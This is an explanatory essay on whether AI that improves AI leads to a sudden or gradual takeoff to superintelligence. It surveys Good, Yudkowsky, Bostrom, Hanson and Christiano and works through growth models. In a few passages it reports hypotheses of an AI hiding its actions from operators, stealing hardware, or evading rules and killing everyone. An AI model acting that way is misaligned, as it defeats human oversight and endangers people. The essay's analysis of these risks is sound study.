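# Superintelligence as a threshold: whether AI that improves AI brings a sudden break or gradual progress

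## What it would mean for superintelligence to be a threshold

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, reserving the term for a system that would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts given ten years to work on a single problem. Some forecasters expect AI progress to speed up so sharply once AI systems can do AI research that superintelligence would follow within months. Others expect fast but gradual change, because diminishing returns, scarce computing power and the time that physical processes take would limit the pace.

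The case for a sudden break starts from the fact that AI progress depends on researchers, computing power ("compute") and ideas. Money buys more chips fairly quickly, but a good researcher takes decades to grow up and train. If AI systems could do the researchers' work, better AI would mean more and better researchers, who would make AI better still. The early computer scientist I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

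The new workforce could be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate its size in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI alone can generate around ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day, and an AI agent uses about 500,000 of them on a research task of up to one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives some twenty million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems, which is far from certain. Even a workforce of that size would not guarantee fast progress.

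### How AI systems improve today

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems better. A company trains a large neural network to predict human-written text, then trains it further on narrower material, including tasks whose answers a program can check, such as coding problems. The model then stays fixed until the company makes another. A new model may be better because it was trained with more compute, better data or better algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms largely by trial and error. They form a hypothesis, design and run an experiment, try to understand the result, and decide what to try next.

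AI developers use training compute to make the final model, experiment compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run finished models, including any that do research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its R&D compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Automated researchers would need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas.

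Better algorithms act like extra hardware. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a given capability requires. By one simple measure, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a company with twice the compute and algorithms three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware delivers 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending rises by a factor of 2.5 and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which together multiply effective compute by a little over 11.

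To measure directly what a model can do, researchers often use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or the time horizon. The ECI, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. The time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR tracks, is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that an AI succeeds at half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives a time horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the time horizon used to double roughly every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. That means yearly growth has risen from a little over threefold to about eightfold.

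On this measure, progress has already sped up while human researchers are still involved. Whether that counts as a break depends on how "break" is defined.

### Four kinds of break

People who predict a break in AI progress mean at least four different things by it, and evidence for one isn't always evidence for another.

A discontinuity is a jump well off the previous trend in some stated measure. It differs from a lasting rise in the growth rate, which can happen without any jump. For example, a quantity that doubles every year would show a discontinuity if it jumped to ten times its trend during a single month early in the third year, then went back to doubling. If it instead began growing tenfold a year from the third year, its growth rate would rise without a jump.

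| End of year | Steady doubling | One tenfold leap, then doubling | Tenfold growth each year from year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 80 | 40 |
| 4 | 16 | 160 | 400 |
| 5 | 32 | 320 | 4,000 |

The leap is impossible to miss. It equals a little over three years of ordinary growth, and afterwards growth continues at its old rate. The change in growth rate is much easier to overlook at first, because monthly growth only rises from about 6% to about 21%. At the end of the third year, the quantity whose growth rate changed is still smaller than the one that leapt, but a year later it is much larger.

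Whether progress looks sudden can also depend on what is measured, so anyone claiming a discontinuity has to specify the measure. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task less than once in a hundred attempts; at 99% it finishes more than a third of the time, and at 99.9% about nine times in ten. A chart of finished tasks would show a sudden new ability even though reliability on each step had risen gradually. Genewein and colleagues accept that some apparent discontinuities in AI are artefacts of this kind.

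Many economists who write about a "singularity" mean only a rise in the growth rate, which doesn't require anything to become infinite. William Nordhaus places the singularity at the moment when economic growth passes 20% a year (Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). In Robin Hanson's far more drastic version, the world economy, which now doubles in about 15 years, would double in between a week and a month.

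Singular growth is growth that, in a model, reaches infinity at a finite date. If a quantity takes a year to double, then six months, then three, and each doubling continues to take half as long as the last, it doubles infinitely many times within two years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality, and treats the date of the infinity as a sign of where the model must fail. He also points out that growth can keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity. If the doubling time halves with each calendar year instead of with each doubling, the quantity doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third. This growth eventually outpaces any exponential, but the quantity remains finite on every date.

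In the remaining sense, a threshold is a point beyond which forecasters can no longer predict what happens. In a 1993 essay that Cunningham also excerpts, the writer Vernor Vinge described the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded". Prediction could fail in this way even if progress were perfectly smooth, if it led to a situation where no past experience applied. Anthropic similarly says that it lacks good intuitions about an economy in which human labour is no longer competitive. Conversely, a steep rise in the growth rate might be quite predictable to someone who had measured its causes.

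The words "fast" and "slow" also need defining. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it is fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes years or decades. But in 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in another passage from Cunningham, defined a slow takeoff as one where world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would involve faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

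### Three candidate thresholds

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" has caused more confusion than any of these. Researchers at METR noted in 2026 that some people use it for any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement, while others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself fully autonomously. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* applied the term to AI that helps speed up AI R&D, and reported that Anthropic saw early signs of it. A month later, Anthropic used the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and wrote, "We are not there yet." Both statements can be true because they use different definitions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found a shared vocabulary covering everything from models that revise their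 own answers to models that conduct AI research.

It is safer to define recursive self-improvement broadly, as AI helping to make better AI, which then helps more, because this definition does not assume that progress will be sudden or gradual. Ord uses the term this way, and explicitly includes cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fade.

People usually want to know whether, and when, one of three more definite things will happen. The first is full automation of AI R&D, the point at which AI can do all of that work without human researchers. The second is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stop growing. The third is superintelligence itself. These are distinct events, and the argument that AI which can build AI will build better AI, faster and faster, until it is superintelligent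 needs a separate premise for each step.

Cunningham and colleagues object to the step in Good's argument from full automation to acceleration, because progress accelerates only if the feedback is strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns and other bottlenecks. A fully automated laboratory might produce a burst of improvements, then slow down as each further one became harder to find. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, calls this outcome a "fizzle". Full automation might also be weak at first. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in a definition that Cunningham reproduces, uses "adequacy" for the moment when machines can just barely keep a sector producing without people. An AI company at that stage could operate without its researchers, but it would lose ground to any rival that kept its own.

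Self-sustaining acceleration could also come before full automation. It assumes that the number of human researchers stays constant, but that number need not be zero. A laboratory where people still choose the research problems could therefore, in principle, reach self-sustaining acceleration.

Acceleration also doesn't have to lead to superintelligence, because it may be slight or stop early. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of model-building more than others. For example, training a model might involve two processes that each use one unit of compute, only one of which AI can improve. Even if AI cuts that process's compute use by a factor of a thousand, the total falls only from 2 units to 1.001. Efficiency has then not quite doubled, and the spurt is over. Other improvements have low limits. Code that already uses a chip at half its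 capacity can get at most twice as fast.

Another possibility in the same paper is that acceleration stays narrow. AI might become extraordinarily good at optimising algorithms, where a quick test shows whether a change worked, but improve much more slowly at work where feedback is scarce or late. Such a system would be superhuman at AI research, but its abilities would be too narrow to count as superintelligence.

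Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software intelligence explosion, but distinguish between the two. They define an intelligence explosion as AI improving AI fast enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. In a software intelligence explosion, this happens through better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues instead use "intelligence explosion" to mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues' definition is more useful because it describes something that could occur.

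Superintelligence does not strictly require recursive self-improvement, which is only one of the four routes that Genewein and colleagues describe. Companies might also get there by scaling up existing methods, finding a new paradigm, or combining many human-level systems into a collective that no group of people could match. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year and that proved sufficient, superintelligence would be a threshold in what AI can do, reached without a break in the trend that led up to it.

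### Capability and its effects

How fast AI improves and how fast the world changes are separate questions. Anthropic observes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring an election forward. Toner and colleagues report that the workshop's participants disagreed about how much skill at AI research would transfer to other fields. Much depends on how many examples a system needs to master a new task, and on whether a field can replace slow trial and error with simulation. Where it cannot, an AI laboratory could make rapid progress for some time before much changed outside it.

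Companies often use their newest models internally before releasing them, so if they keep their progress secret, steady acceleration inside a company might look like a sudden jump to everyone else. Toner and colleagues take seriously the possibility of such a strategic surprise, in which enormous progress has few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate in the world.

The dispute matters in practice because it affects how much warning people would get. At ten times today's pace, five years of progress would take six months, which is less time than many legislatures spend on a single law. Chan and colleagues worry most about areas where AI speeds up a threat more than its remedy. For example, AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to people one at a time. Ord adds that bigger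 steps between successive models would remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A rise in the growth rate would at least show up in measurements, provided that people outside the companies can see them, whereas a true jump might give no measurable warning. Even good measurements may not settle the dispute in time. Toner and colleagues found that those who expect an explosion and those who expect a plateau can both explain away contrary evidence, the first by calling an obstacle temporary and the second by saying that the hard part is yet to come.

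## Arguments for a sudden rise and for a gradual one

### Good, Vinge and the missing premise

People argued about the speed of takeoff for decades before there was much to measure, and most positions in today's dispute date from before 2020. The oldest is I. J. Good's, from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

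Much of Good's argument holds up. If people built the machine, and it is better than they are at building machines, it can probably build one better than itself, and that one could do the same. But each machine can be better than the last without capability rising much overall. Suppose the first successor is 10% more capable than its designer, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on the one before, yet none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. If each gains a full 10% instead, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as capable as the first machine. Good's premises are consistent with both cases. To get an explosion, he also needed to assume that the gains don't shrink too quickly as the easy improvements run out, and that each round is reasonably quick.

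The philosopher David Chalmers later stated a premise of this kind, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes it as the key issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). If the thesis is true, the gains no longer shrink. But it is a claim about how hard minds are to design, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not support it.

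Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that progress would be rapid. Animals often solve problems no faster than natural selection does, whereas humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such mental simulations faster still would outpace humans as humans outpaced animals, and would create even more intelligent successors "on a still-shorter time scale". The argument is strongest for problems that thinking alone can solve, and weaker for AI research, where someone has to run experiments and wait for the results.

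Vinge also doubted that speed was enough, because a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. He called sped-up human thought "weak superhumanity" and expected the strong kind to be profoundly different, though he found it hard to say how.

Vinge also claimed that prediction would fail. A science fiction writer, he described other writers running into an "opaque wall across the future", as even their most careful extrapolations now reached the unknowable before long. This doesn't support a sudden rise, because prediction could fail even if progress were smooth. It counts a little against Vinge's confidence about speed, since anyone whose models fail beyond a certain point should also be unsure how fast things move beyond it.

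Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described one sign that no singularity was coming: hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. Hardware has kept improving instead.

### Yudkowsky on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, made Good's missing premise the main question. He asked how much intelligence an AI gains by using its existing intelligence to get faster hardware or better algorithms for itself. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment.

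He introduced the idea with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction dies away if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. The team pulled out a control rod in steps, and the neutron level rose and flattened out each time until *k* reached 1.0006. The neutron level then doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down.

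About 0.6% of neutrons come out late, and this reactor's *k* stayed above 1 only because of them. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of a feedback loop depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it adds. Yudkowsky cautioned that uranium proves nothing about minds, but the example does show how a small change in a feedback loop can make a process keep growing instead of leveling off.

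He then described three possible worlds. In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is well below 1. Many computing problems require exponentially more work for each further step in performance, so an AI that puts work *w* into improving itself gets back only something like the logarithm of *w*. If the logarithm is to base 10, a million units of work return 6 units. Adding those 6 to the original million raises the next return by less than three millionths of a unit, so self-improvement almost stops after the first round. In Yudkowsky's sketch of this world, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one would, and life goes on much as before for centuries.

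Logarithmic returns still produce steady progress if the inputs grow exponentially, and effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Such returns would, however, rule out progress that accelerates through AI's own output alone.

In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the rate of growth. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the rounds are short. Yudkowsky argues for an explosion on the grounds that humans made all their progress from farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could put its gains into both, so its growth should be much steeper than ours.

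This is a good reason to expect AI to have a feedback loop that human history lacked. It is little help in judging how strong the loop is, because that depends on how hard the improvements are to find. Yudkowsky treated the size of the returns as an open problem and thought researchers could hope for rough answers at most.

### Bostrom's formula and the crossover point

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put similar ideas into a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, explains it in *Superintelligence 6*:

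rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. He thought a moderate or fast takeoff was likely.

The important moment in his account is the "crossover", after which the system's own actions are the main cause of its further improvement. Grace shows how far an ordinary useful tool is from this point by supposing that Google made its search engine 10% faster to use. If its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is far too small to notice. To reach crossover, a product would have to do most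 of the work of making it.

The formula is true by definition, so whether the rise is sudden or gradual depends on how its two terms change. Bostrom's argument has two stages, one from human-level AI to crossover and another from crossover to superintelligence.

In the first stage, Bostrom expected human-level AI to attract money and talent, and recalcitrance to stay level or fall. A project could buy far more hardware, or have its AI quickly read everything on the internet. Grace objects that developers would probably use up such easy gains before reaching human level. She has turned out to be right about the reading, since language models learn from huge amounts of human text long before they can do anything like research. She also used renewable energy to check whether attention speeds up a technology. Government funding rose steeply around 1980, after the 1979 oil crisis, yet she saw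 surprisingly little relationship between funding and measures of progress. A single case doesn't prove much, but Bostrom's argument requires an effect large enough for one project to produce more useful inputs for itself than the rest of the world does.

The second stage requires recalcitrance not to grow much after crossover. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked out what happens if it does. Intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant and the system's contribution is proportional to its intelligence. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, a system twice as intelligent does twice as much research on improvements twice as hard to find. The two effects roughly cancel, so intelligence grows by about the same amount each year instead of by the same percentage.

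Even exponential growth is less dramatic than "explosion" suggests, because the doublings come at regular intervals, which could be long. Doublings speed up only if the system becomes easier to improve as it advances (its "recalcitrance" falls) or its contribution to its own improvement grows faster than its intelligence.

Benthall thought rising recalcitrance was more likely, at least for prediction, which he took to be part of every kind of intelligence. An AI can improve the accuracy of its calculations only until they are perfect, and their speed only up to the limit of its hardware. After that, it needs new hardware or data from the outside world. He concluded that self-improvement through algorithms alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. But Benthall showed only that perfect inference is a limit, not how close current systems are to it. If they are far below it, they could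 still improve a great deal before the limit affects the forecast.

### Hanson on shared innovation

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that AI could transform growth. In one of his models, where computers can run copies of human minds, the world economy doubles within months. But he doubts that one project could leave everyone else behind.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, which they later published with the transcript of a live debate from 2011. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces Hanson's description of the scenario he finds implausible, in which a small team with a single AI system and tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI software, applies it, and rapidly outgrows its rivals. Hanson thinks progress comes from very many smaller innovations, spread across many organisations that copy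 and trade with each other. During the debate he asked why one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon reach the others. He has also asked why earlier tools for improving tools didn't lead to explosions, if such tools can. An earlier example is the set of computer tools that the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed in the 1960s to help people build still better tools.

Hanson has a good answer to the story about a small team. Nobody now expects ten people to build superintelligence, and the leading AI companies have thousands of staff and enormous computing budgets. But his premise that no single AI contributes more than a tiny share of progress is less reassuring than it was. One AI agent may well be insignificant, but a company that can run millions of them might do more AI research than all its competitors' human staff combined, and nothing would oblige it to publish the results. Hanson's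 reasoning about trade may also fail if larger AI projects innovate more than proportionally to their size, because a larger project could then sell every innovation it made and still keep pulling ahead.

### Christiano and the slightly worse system

Paul Christiano stated the best-known version of the gradual view in 2018. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. That AI would have nearly as large an effect, so the most capable systems will arrive in a world that their predecessors have already transformed.

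Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. He also argued from investors' incentives. If a developer can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could probably have raised half as much to train one that would transform the world without taking it over, and made a fortune in the meantime.

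The premise that a worse version comes first is hard to dispute, although Christiano conceded that nuclear weapons were a big exception to the gradual pattern. The premise that the worse version has nearly the same effect is much less secure. If a single mistake ruins a 100-step task, an AI that gets 95% of steps right is nearly useless for it, even though it is only slightly worse per step than one that gets 99% right. Christiano could reply that developers will pass through 96%, 97% and 98% first, which is a good reply if that takes them a year or two but not if it takes a week.

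AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the argument that human evolution is a precedent for a sudden jump in AI, since humans differ little from other apes but achieve far more. Christiano calls this the best argument against his view that progress will be gradual, but still a weak one. Evolution never selected apes for scientific progress, he argues, whereas developers will select AI for usefulness at every stage.

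### What the output-doubling test measures

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He meant this definition to make the disagreement testable. He expects the same pattern at other speeds, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

Christiano would call a rise slow even if world output doubled in eight years, then in four, then two, then one. Yearly growth would go from 9% to 19%, 41% and 100%, and after fifteen years the economy would be sixteen times its original size. By comparison, world output has recently grown by 3% or 4% a year, which doubles it in roughly twenty years.

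Much of the dispute is about warning time. Both sides can expect the same eventual speed but differ over whether people would first spend some years in a visibly changing world. The word *slow* is also misleading. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a discussion of the forecaster Tom Davidson's work, points out that if two curves reach superintelligence on the same date, the "slow" one is higher at every moment before it. On that comparison, slow takeoff means that AI changes the world sooner. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the date isn't fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to take longer, so they may expect big effects later than he does. Both comparisons are correct, but only the first assumes the same date for superintelligence.

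The test's result also depends on AI's share of the economy. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI improves gradually but is too small a part of total output to affect it until very late. Suppose, for example, that AI begins as 0.01% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%.

| End of year | Everything else | AI | Total | Growth over the year |
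|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0.01 | 100.0 | |
| 1 | 103.0 | 0.1 | 103.1 | 3% |
| 2 | 106.1 | 1 | 107.1 | 4% |
| 3 | 109.3 | 10 | 119.3 | 11% |
| 4 | 112.6 | 100 | 212.6 | 78% |
| 5 | 115.9 | 1,000 | 1,115.9 | 425% |

In this example, AI grows at a constant rate. Anyone watching world output would notice nothing for the first two years, but by the end of the fifth year output has grown more than elevenfold.

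It isn't clear whether this takeoff is slow. In the annual figures, output doubles over the first four years and doesn't double within a single year until the fifth, so the takeoff counts as slow. When output is measured continuously, the first one-year doubling starts early in the fourth year, before any four-year doubling is complete. The takeoff is then fast if the four-year period has to end before the one-year period starts. If the two periods may end at the same moment, every takeoff counts as slow, because a growing economy that has doubled within a year has also at least doubled over the four years ending at that moment.

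The test is still useful for economies that speed up over a decade or more, but it is a poor guide when the whole change happens within five years. Even a clear result could come too late to help, because a dangerous system might do irreversible harm before economic output had changed much.

### Yudkowsky's replies in 2021

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in September 2021, and the two then argued directly. His main objection was that most of the economy cannot absorb a small improvement in intelligence. He argued that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but then spend years getting permission to sell it, and that housing is scarce mainly because building it is illegal in so many places. A company close to superintelligence might well have the technology for a true self-driving car, but he thought the world would end years before regulators approved it. He therefore expected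 output to grow at about 5% a year until an AI could get around the rules altogether, at which point it would kill everyone.

If this is right, the result of Christiano's test could be "fast" even if AI itself had improved smoothly. Christiano thought the objection was weak, because factories, solar panels, robots, chips and mining equipment offer plenty of room for growth, and it would be strange if every country blocked all of them. Google was already about 1% of the US economy, and he could imagine it and its peers reaching 10–20% without AI spreading everywhere.

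Yudkowsky also denied that a nearly complete technology has nearly the full effect. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas carried even a tenth as many transactions. A gradual rise in ability could also cause a sudden change in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing might do nothing suspicious, because it would expect its operators to catch it, while one that could hide everything would be free to act. This argument assumes that the AI has aims its developers would want to stop, and that it considers the risk of getting caught when it plans.

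On self-improvement, he again used the comparison with a reactor. Multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are almost the same, but with the first the reaction dies away and with the second it grows without limit. "Mediocre at self-improvement" might therefore precede "great at self-improvement" by days. Christiano answered that if some AI could run away in a day, then years earlier there would have been one that could do it in a month, and that one would have run away first. At some point AI would make the whole field of AI research twice as productive, and perhaps six months later it would do so again, and then again three months after that. He too expected the process to accelerate dramatically, but he thought it would overtake human research when it was about as fast as human research, with doublings that took something like a year.

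They also disagreed about investment. Christiano argued that once an industry spends enough money, it has already found the big improvements that are cheap to make. The Go program AlphaGo looked like a leap because a large laboratory had entered a field that individual programmers had led. He thought nobody could repeat that with trillions of dollars invested in AI. Yudkowsky thought the decisive system might come from an unusual approach that few others were funding, much as the Wright brothers' aeroplane owed little to the money then going into transport. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending jumped from $100 billion to a trillion in a single year. He also thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research and then one day changed their minds.

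Their attempts to agree on a bet mostly failed. Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, would earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double its income annually. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if it stagnated for five years or if it took a massive leap within two. He granted that 10% growth in world output, clearly due to AI, would look like the start of Christiano's scenario, but he had no comparable early sign for his own. A long run of smooth progress can therefore count for Christiano without counting much against Yudkowsky. The time horizons of AI models have since grown from seconds to hours over several years, which looks more like Christiano's scenario, though faster. But Yudkowsky's prediction is about a threshold that he thinks AI has yet to cross.

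Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less than their tone suggests. Though Christiano is seen as the gradualist, he gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### The arguments since 2025

Recent defenders of a sudden rise no longer treat Good's conclusion as obvious. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to supply the premise he left out. It compares how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort has to grow to sustain that improvement. If software improves faster, AI that does the research can more than make up for diminishing returns, and progress accelerates. The paper concludes that software probably does improve faster, but acknowledges that a fixed supply of chips and the months needed to train each new model would slow progress.

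Accounts of an intelligence explosion have also changed. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, one AI rewrites its own code, buys or steals hardware, and orders custom proteins by email to build molecular machines. In the 2025 version, AI systems take over the ordinary work of AI development and produce dramatically better systems within months, which Bostrom would have called a moderate takeoff. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) departs further from the 2013 scenario. It predicts that AI will speed up research enough to produce a century of technological progress in a few years, perhaps twenty or thirty times the normal pace. The result would be a series of new weapons and political upheavals rather than a single decisive event.

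People who apply Christiano's test to current AI disagree about the result. Some say that a slow takeoff has already begun. Others expect AI to improve so quickly that superintelligence will arrive before weaker systems have had time to double the economy. That would be a fast takeoff by his definition, even if no single step were sudden. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reviewed that year's evidence and concluded that none of it clearly settled the main debates between optimists and sceptics about AI progress.

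The gradual view has also changed, because it is now hard to deny that AI helps build AI. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that models are becoming central to AI development and are getting much better at each narrow task it involves. But it predicts that friction will use up a growing part of the benefit, because more work will be wasted or repeated as companies add agents and compute. It also draws on the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that progress gets harder as scientists understand more about intelligence. This is Benthall's rising recalcitrance with a more concrete cause. If every round wasted the same third of its potential gain, the loop would be weaker but could still accelerate, whereas losses that kept rising with each added agent would eventually stop it.

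## Growth models of AI that improves AI

Such losses may only weaken the feedback or may eventually stop it, depending on their size, which verbal arguments can't settle. A model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 at least makes it possible to state the question exactly. It was meant to explain how technology improves across a whole economy, and forecasters have since adapted it to AI.

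### The Jones model

Ord writes the model's central equation like this:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for researcher productivity. The disputes are mostly about λ and β.

λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

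β allows for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, a fourfold improvement in A halves the growth rate. With a fixed research staff, percentage growth keeps slowing whenever β is above zero. Jones explained steady growth by exponential growth in the number of people, which offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

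Growth stays steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as L. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. If r is 1.2, efficiency doubles 1.2 times whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the historical growth rates of A and L, without knowing λ or β separately.

### Replacing researchers with copies

A company can copy an automated researcher like any other program, and can run as many copies as its compute allows. If better algorithms halve the compute each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, even today's rate of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

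In the model, this means replacing L with C · A, where C is the compute available for running AI researchers:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A again gives a growth rate of δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). If C is fixed, the growth rate rises as A improves when r, the ratio λ/β, is greater than 1, stays constant when r equals 1, and falls when r is less than 1.

Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, rather than the ratio λ/β. The boundary is at 1 for both, but their values usually differ elsewhere. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, for example, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1.

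Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson based their 2025 case for a software intelligence explosion on this condition. Suppose research effort has doubled every twelve months and AI software every ten, which makes r equal to 1.2. The growth in effort has offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas and kept the pace steady. Once AI does the research, the workforce grows as fast as the software, doubling every ten months instead of the twelve needed for a steady pace, so progress speeds up. If software had instead doubled every fifteen months, r would be 0.8, the automated workforce would grow too slowly to keep the pace steady, and progress would slow down.

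A feedback loop alone is not enough to make growth accelerate. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) illustrates this with a system that turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of the output. Its inputs grow by 2 units, or 1%. When inputs reach 400, the system needs 40 units of output to keep growing at 1%. If it produces only 30, growth falls to 0.75%, even though output has risen and the system still reinvests a tenth of it.

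Davidson and colleagues also give a historical case in which the returns were high enough for growth to accelerate. The world's population was about 200 million in the year 0, and its next five doublings took roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people produced more food and found better ways to farm. Population growth has since slowed, and they expect every acceleration of this kind to end as the system nears some limit.

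*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that growth models of this family generally produce explosive growth once an economy can reinvest its output to make more labour, so the result is not specific to AI research. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also relies on the Jones model to discuss an intelligence explosion. It concludes that returns to software research could be high enough to produce one, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

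### How quickly acceleration builds up

In the model, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table is calculated assuming that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes six months.

| β | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3.2 months | 3.7 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
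| 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% longer | 15.3 months | 8.3 years |

When r is 1.2, the first ten doublings, which improve efficiency about a thousandfold, take a little over a year less than they would at a constant pace. That acceleration is hardly an explosion. The next ten doublings would take less than two years, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite about seven and a half years after the start. So even with r above 1, AI progress could look only somewhat faster than before for several years.

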